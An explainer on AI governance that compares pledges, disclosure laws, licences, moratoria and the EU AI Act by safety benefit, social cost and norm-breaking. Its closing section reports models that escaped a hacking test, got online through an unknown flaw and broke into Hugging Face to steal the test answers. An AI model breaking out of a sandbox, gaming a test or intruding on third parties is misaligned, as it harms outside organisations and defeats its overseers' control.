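# Light-touch and heavy-handed AI governance: comparing policies by safety benefit, social cost and norm-breaking

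## How restrictive AI policies are compared

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is new. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them, as Curl and Rozenshtein report in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI. The bills cover issues such as faked campaign images, biased hiring software and chatbots that talk to children. A smaller set of policies addresses the risk that one of the most capable AI systems contributes to a catastrophe. These proposals range from a voluntary promise to a ban with prison terms, and people who agree that the danger is real still disagree about how much restriction it justifies.

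### The technology and the harms

Developers train an AI model by feeding it very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs improve. The computing power this takes is called compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations or in chips. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^26 operations, above which a rule applies. Frontier developers are the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

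Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can change the model or withdraw it. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An order to shut down a model is therefore much less effective once its weights are public.

The policies aim to prevent two kinds of harm. The first is misuse, in which a person uses a model to attack computer networks or to make a biological or chemical weapon that they would otherwise lack the skill to make. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives put forward in July 2026, covers both. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill's definition of catastrophic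 risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Drawing a line around dangerous abilities is difficult because most of them are also useful. A model that can discuss virology in detail might speed up vaccine research or help somebody build a weapon, depending on who uses it. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who conclude from this that safety is not a property of a model and that restricting what models can do is misguided. Anyone who fully accepts this argument will reject most of the stricter measures before weighing their costs.

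### From pledge to treaty

Here are the main measures in rough order of restrictiveness, meaning how far each one limits what a developer may do.

1. A pledge is a promise without legal force. Most frontier developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, test their models before launch, as Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes in the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026).
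2. A disclosure law makes developers publish information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for those that fail to.
3. An audit brings in an outsider to check what the developer has disclosed. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.
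4. A licence turns the default around, so that a developer may not train or release a model until an official agrees. A bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal comes close. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
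5. An emergency order is a command to suspend a model because officials judge that harm is imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department issue such orders, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
6. A moratorium halts a whole class of activity, such as large training runs or the building of data centres, whether or not anyone has found fault with a particular project.
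7. A treaty cap sets a ceiling on training compute that binds every country that signs.

The order is debatable in places. An emergency power that officials use once in ten years may restrict developers less than a licence they need for every release. Bills also combine several measures. For example, a bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press).

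The harshness of a measure's penalties also does not determine how much it achieves. Curl and Rozenshtein cite deterrence research which found that the certainty of getting caught matters far more than the severity of the punishment. A modest fine backed by good monitoring might well change more behaviour than a twenty-year sentence that nobody expects a court to impose.

### Three yardsticks

Restrictiveness describes a measure without saying whether it is any good. For that, three separate questions help.

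The first criterion is safety benefit, meaning how much a measure reduces the chance or size of serious harm. A smoke alarm, for example, doesn't prevent fires, but it reduces the harm they do by waking people in time to get out. The benefit depends on what would have happened without the measure. A second alarm in the same hallway adds very little, and so does a law requiring tests that every developer already runs and would keep running without it.

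Social cost is everything society loses because of a measure. Airport security delays every passenger by a few minutes, though nearly all of them are harmless, and passengers lose some privacy when an officer opens a bag. The social cost of an AI policy includes spending on compliance, delayed or lost benefits, and any loss of privacy or freedom. The harm from delay is easy to underestimate because nobody can identify the patients who would have recovered if a drug had arrived two years sooner.

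Norm-breaking is how far a measure departs from accepted legal and political practice. Suppose a town has a hygiene code with inspections and a right of appeal, but the council bypasses it and passes a special resolution closing one named restaurant. If the kitchen was filthy, the closure may make diners safer, and the town loses only one restaurant. But the council has now shown that it can close a business by name, and it might next do so to an owner who has annoyed the mayor. This risk is an example of a precedent effect, which is what a measure makes easier to do afterwards, for other purposes or by other officials.

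Strict AI policies are not always the ones that break norms. Some officials in the Trump administration have said that they would like the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", Londono writes in the Washington Examiner. Drug approval is among the most restrictive forms of American regulation, but it is a long-established practice with known procedures. A government can also break with practice without passing any new restriction, by stretching an old law to cover something lawmakers never had in mind. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare this habit to the shortcuts programmers take under deadline, which work for now but make the next change harder. They argue that the United States has been accumulating such "regulatory debt" in technology policy for decades, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency instead,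 which would mean more government than today but might break fewer norms.

Precedent effects are the hardest to measure because they lie in the future, and most accounts of them are predictions by a policy's opponents. The best evidence is what happened after similar policies in the past.

### Before or after the harm, and how far up the chain

Timing is one of the main influences on a measure's benefit and social cost. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish interventions that try to prevent a harm (ex ante) from those that respond once it has happened (ex post). Licences and compulsory tests before release are mainly preventive, while incident reports and orders to take down content are mainly responsive. Liability, the duty to pay for damage, does some of both. A company pays after the harm occurs, but the prospect of paying makes it more careful beforehand.

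The case for prevention is stronger when nobody can undo the harm, or when it arrives too fast for a response. An attack on a power grid meets both conditions. But prevention requires predicting the harm in advance, and for a technology with so many uses, the resulting rule can easily cover too much. Responding afterwards lets society learn from what actually went wrong, but does little for the people already harmed. Developers pay to comply with preventive rules and typically pass the cost on to customers, whereas under an after-the-fact regime the victims pay first and then try to recover the money through courts that may be slow and expensive. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that a working system will need some of each approach.

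The trade-off is especially awkward for catastrophic risks, because waiting makes the least sense for these harms, but there is also the least past experience from which to write a sensible rule. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about which of these two facts is more alarming.

The other feature is where in the supply chain a measure applies. Curl and Rozenshtein set out seven stages: chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that build applications, the platforms that support them, and end users. Measures near the start of the chain are blunter because the firms there know least about how the technology will be used. Chips are general-purpose, so an export control that keeps advanced chips from a country holds back its medical research and climate modelling as much as its weapons programmes. A company that runs an application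 can be far more precise, for example by forbidding customers to generate political advertisements without restricting other uses. But it has to monitor what customers do, which is hard at scale.

Controlling the supply of AI chips is a blunt policy, chosen mostly because it can reach people whom courts cannot, such as foreign governments and anonymous criminals. A few companies also dominate the top of the supply chain. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them. Chips can also be counted, and large data centres can be seen from space.

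However, all controls on compute assume that dangerous abilities need a lot of it. If better algorithms let a small cluster do what once took a huge one, the controls won't restrict those abilities. Heavy use of the controls also encourages the people they restrict to find ways around them. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that limits on chip exports may have unintentionally led the Chinese developer DeepSeek to build efficient models.

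Cloud companies can enforce restrictions faster, since they can cut off a customer at once. Some researchers would use this power to enforce a licence for large training runs. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials with broad power to cut off computing might use it against companies the governing party dislikes. So the same policy can rate well on safety benefit and badly on precedent. The costs also depend a good deal on who in the supply chain carries the duty.

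### "Light-touch" and "heavy-handed"

Instead of making these distinctions, people in political debates mostly use two labels. Light-touch governance leaves developers free to act and relies mainly on pledges, disclosure or liability. Heavy-handed governance forbids, licenses, caps or stops an activity in advance. Opponents of such rules coined the term "heavy-handed", and supporters rarely apply it to their own proposals, so "restrictive" is more neutral.

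Londono (2026) argued on 13 November, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, that members of the incoming Congress have an appetite for heavy-handed regulation, but any bill must survive the veto of an administration that prefers a light touch. In Londono's view, this leaves room for modest legislation that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. The argument is partly about which bills can pass, since a strict bill that cannot become law has no safety benefit. It does not show that the modest bill would be the better policy if both could pass.

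In the Washington Examiner in May 2026, Londono argued against restrictive AI policies on their merits. Thirty years ago, no regulator foresaw online shopping or the small businesses that depend on the internet, and tight early rules might have prevented them. Londono also argued that voluntary testing already gives the government some warning of dangerous models, and that an administration that tightens the rules at each advance will adopt harsher ones when stronger models arrive. The internet comparison is persuasive about unforeseeable benefits but less helpful for irreversible harms, which the early internet did not obviously threaten.

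Others on this side worry more about state power. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill as an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech, and contrasts this with a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI between 2025 and 2032. In remarks reported in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, and that companies that want to slow down are free to do so.

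Supporters of restriction fear a mistake that cannot be corrected. Sanders told the Associated Press that a superintelligence "could act independently of human control". The bill's supporters include current employees of AI companies, such as the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, compares the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill looks much less extreme if that comparison is apt, but absurd if AI is more like the internet.

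Supporters also respond to the other side's fears. China regulates AI more heavily at national level than the United States does but has kept catching up, according to *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an opinion piece on the New York State Senate's site. Curl and Rozenshtein describe why companies may struggle to slow down by themselves, since competition can push developers to cut corners on safety work that brings them no market advantage. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to a rival.

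The division crosses party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, both called for restrictions at a Washington event in September 2026, NPR reported. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, looks ahead to a Democratic Congress but rejects Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres, arguing that slowing down would let China write the rules.

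The labels "light-touch" and "heavy-handed" imply a judgment. Londono uses "light-touch" for what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls deregulation in *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. The labels also conflate how strict a rule is with how many people it affects. The FRONTIER Act's audits would be demanding, but the bill concentrates on the largest developers and the most advanced models, so very few people who work with AI would be audited. A requirement that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers sounds mild and wouldn't stop anyone's research, but it would cover many people who have done nothing suspicious and create a record of who rents computing power. Mild rules can also become burdensome in combination. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, accepts that a federal AI framework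 could do good, but only if it overrides state law, because a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

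## Voluntary pledges and disclosure laws in the United States

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about how they would develop and release powerful models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress has not yet passed such regulation.

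The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, research the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set up no way of checking whether they did any of this.

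### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to check from outside whether the 16 signatories had kept their eight promises. They broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only where these showed that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, a modest rate for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the promises.

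The average score was 54%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) The low scores on security are worrying because nobody can recall stolen weights.

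The scores are best read as a measure of how much compliance the companies had documented in public. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its most valuable files. Some signatories also barely develop models. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half the companies got full marks by default because they made no models that generate either.

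The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government body access to their models, and no company scored a point on the promise to help citizens understand AI. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that followed averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the scores mostly reflect differences that existed before the pledge, and the pledge's safety benefit was small.

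Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, adopt one approach across several countries, and avoid designing everything around legal risk. But a public promise can give the impression that a company is acting when it has changed nothing. Wang and colleagues advise governments to make promises specific, aim them at the companies they fit, and require each company to report what it did, for example six months after signing.

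Later pledges have fared no better. In 2024, 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an outside tracker of those promises in which Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

### The June 2026 order and the September Accord

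The Trump administration nearly adopted a stronger policy in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Some officials called for drug-style approval of AI models, while the White House drafted an executive order under which developers would voluntarily give the government access to new models 90 days early. The White House withdrew the draft on 21 May after objections from technology executives and Trump's own advisers, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

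Trump signed a softer version on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Developers that decline face no penalty, and under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that could help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

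The order probably adds little safety. Most frontier developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the order mostly extends existing practice to more agencies, as CSIS notes. The extra agencies might still notice something the Commerce Department's testers would miss, since the NSA knows a great deal about hacking. But the order would give them no power to delay the release if they found something alarming.

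By September several companies had disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that the administration now uses for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

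1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

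The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

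On paper, the Accord improves on the 2023 promises. Outside audits and board oversight are more specific than a general commitment to advance safety research, and a product team may find it harder to ignore a board committee than a safety team that reports to the same executives. But the auditors report to the board, and unless companies publish the audit reports, outsiders won't be able to tell a thorough audit from a cursory one, which was the main flaw Wang and colleagues found in the earlier pledge. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, are not among the six companies in the Accord.

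### How California arrived at SB 53

California's legislature has twice tried to put promises like these into law. Its first attempt, SB 1047, was far stricter than anything federal officials had proposed. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including copies and lightly modified versions, and companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers' identities. The later law also lacks SB 1047's pre-training safety procedures, annual audits and larger penalties, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). CSIS reports that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

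The bill passed in 2024, and eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection), but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove as dangerous.

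Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drew on it for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement after critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It also dropped the duties on cloud companies. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

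Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not cover small, dangerous models. That objection applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed, because SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test for its main duties.

### What the two state laws require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

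A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles risks from models that its own staff use. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why.

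Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. She complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the original text with one closely modelled on California's. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text, published in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

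| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
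| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Registration | None | A filing every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| New reporting duties need | A new statute | A rule from a new state office |

In both states, smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules.

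New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration filing. This requirement is only a little like a licence, since the filing covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the Act gives the office no power to refuse one because a model seems dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office's power to add reporting duties may matter more in the long run, because it lets the office respond to new risks without waiting for legislators. That power also makes the law's eventual burden harder to predict.

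### What disclosure achieves

The most useful part of both laws is that they give voluntary promises some legal force. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company falsely told the public that an outside auditor had approved its controls under the White House Accord, California might well have a case.

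But each developer writes its own framework and can weaken it later, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that rates its new model as dangerous can publish that assessment and release the model anyway, if its framework allows it. The $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue test, and it is trivial for the leading developers, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

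The laws also require little that the leading companies weren't already doing. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. For a careful company, the main effect may be to make backsliding harder. A developer under pressure from a faster rival could once quietly drop a safety test. Now, if its framework includes that test, it must run it, publish a change of policy or break the law. This benefit is hard to measure because it consists of safety cuts that companies would otherwise have made.

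There is little evidence so far that the laws have changed any company's conduct. SB 53 is less than a year old, and the state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change seems to have been a response to the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, rather than to anything the law had made OpenAI disclose.

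That incident also supports the most common criticism of disclosure laws, that they don't stop anything. SB 53 did not prevent the hack, which California officials said fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or a developer losing control of a model, but only if somebody is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a realised catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers without causing harm on that scale may fit none of these categories. Wiener thinks Newsom should have kept the original bill.

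Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify whether companies comply. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom admitting that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Supporters reply that disclosure produces the information that later rules will need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, presents disclosure as a way to ease the trade-off between regulating too early and waiting too long. Company reports let legislators see which safety practices exist and where they fail before deciding what to require. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology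 that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the "information infrastructure" for future policy.

This reply is convincing only if the right information reaches the state, and the OpenAI case shows that it may not. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, because crashes are rare and the lessons from a crash come too late for its victims. SB 53 doesn't require a report until events are much closer to actual harm. In 2026 the public learned about models breaking out of tests mostly because companies chose to disclose it. Ziosi accepts much of this and recommends that California ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and build its capacity to evaluate models. Lowering the reporting threshold would add some paperwork for developers and make the supporters' argument much stronger.

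The public will also see less than the state does. Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, and the annual summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. Legislators argued that a detailed report could help an attacker or hamper the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable, but the restrictions leave outside researchers dependent on officials to notice patterns.

Lawmakers do seem to build on disclosure laws. New York copied most of California's text, and Illinois has since passed a similar law that also makes third-party evaluation compulsory, a requirement that California and New York had both dropped. But if Congress adopted California's rules and overrode state law at the same time, those initial rules could become the most that any state may require.

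### What the laws cost

Neither state's law contains an estimate of companies' compliance costs, but they are probably small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. A company that already publishes a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, can put the required information there. The main duties also apply to very few companies. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, but start-ups and university laboratories are unlikely to need to hire compliance staff.

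Differences between state rules add some expense. From January 2027, a company reporting an incident in both California and New York will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, even though California allows 15 days. New York will also charge large developers for the new office's operating costs. But both states have tried to limit duplication by letting officials accept incident reports that meet an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

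Neither law delays a product or restricts what a model may do, so they do little of the harm that critics of restrictive regulation fear. The greater harm may be complacency. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security applies to any measure that mainly requires documents but lets politicians say they have dealt with AI safety.

### When a request is hard to refuse

The state laws break few norms. Legislators debated them in public, they apply to every company above a stated size, and governments have long required businesses to disclose risks and report accidents. Pledges aren't legally binding, but companies may feel pressure to sign them because the federal government buys their products, controls their exports and can investigate them. When the Biden White House announced the 2023 promises, it added that it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe". Basu writes that Trump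 "extracted" the Accord. A company may sign a pledge because it agrees with it or because it fears the consequences of refusing, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

Informal pressure avoids the procedures that normally restrain officials. A company can challenge a regulator's order in court, but not an informal request. Officials can also ask more of a company they dislike than of its rivals without having to explain why. The June order could allow such unequal treatment because its threshold for a covered model depends on classified tests, and officials help choose which partners get early access, which is commercially valuable.

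Ten days after Trump signed that order, the government issued an export control directive that barred people without US citizenship from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS does not suggest that officials were punishing Anthropic for refusing a request, and the company already had a testing agreement. But any developer deciding whether to hand over its next model "voluntarily" now knows that the government can restrict who uses a model it is worried about.

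Companies can use informal channels too. The early-access period fell from 90 days to 30 after technology executives objected, and the public had no formal chance to comment on either number. When companies and officials settle safety policy in private, the result may be too harsh on a firm out of favour or too lenient on firms with friends in the White House.

Speed is a reasonable argument for informal pressure. A president can get six companies to agree to outside audits in an afternoon, while a statute may take years, and waiting was also risky after a summer in which AI models had broken into real systems. The agreement is also easy to abandon if it turns out to be a mistake. The danger is that an official who can obtain a safety audit with a phone call can use the same method to ask for something else, such as a change in how a model answers questions about the president. Under SB 53,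 by contrast, the attorney general must bring a civil case to collect even a $1 million fine, and the company can defend itself.

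## The EU AI Act: binding duties backed by fines

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns many of the promises companies made to the White House into legal duties, and officials can fine developers that neglect them. It also regulates much more than frontier models. Lawmakers originally wrote it for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that ranks job applicants. Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that they added a chapter on general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The two parts fit together badly in places, which has made the Act harder to enforce.

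### What model developers must do

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used to train it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties apply wherever the company is based.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024). That threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, and the Act has no revenue test. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold that it considers equally dangerous. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25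 operations by mid-2025, so the Act reaches more developers than the state laws, but still very few.

Developers of these models must:

- test them, including by red-teaming
- assess and reduce the risks they pose
- protect the models and the computers they run on
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"

The risks include weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, as in the American laws, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

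A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has told signatories that they can expect "increased trust", which gives companies a reason to sign even if they dislike parts of the code.

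### New powers and postponed rules

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company also risks a fine if it refuses a request for information, gives misleading answers or blocks an evaluation, according to a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

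If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before any such request, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the developer. The Act is not a licensing system, since developers don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, but the power to request a withdrawal gives officials considerable influence after launch.

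While these powers were coming into force, lawmakers postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which would have started to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late, and keeping the original timetable would have risked a large increase in costs. The table shows the new timetable.

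| Part of the Act | Whom it mainly affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as manipulative systems | Anyone selling or using them | In force |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | Companies that make or use such systems | From 2 August 2026, with four extra months for older generators to mark their output |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Companies that make or use such systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
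| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Manufacturers | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Model developers | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

The regulation that loosened the Act also added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test of their hacking ability. The company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and had given them no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software around them, got online and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks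 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, during the incident, also took part.

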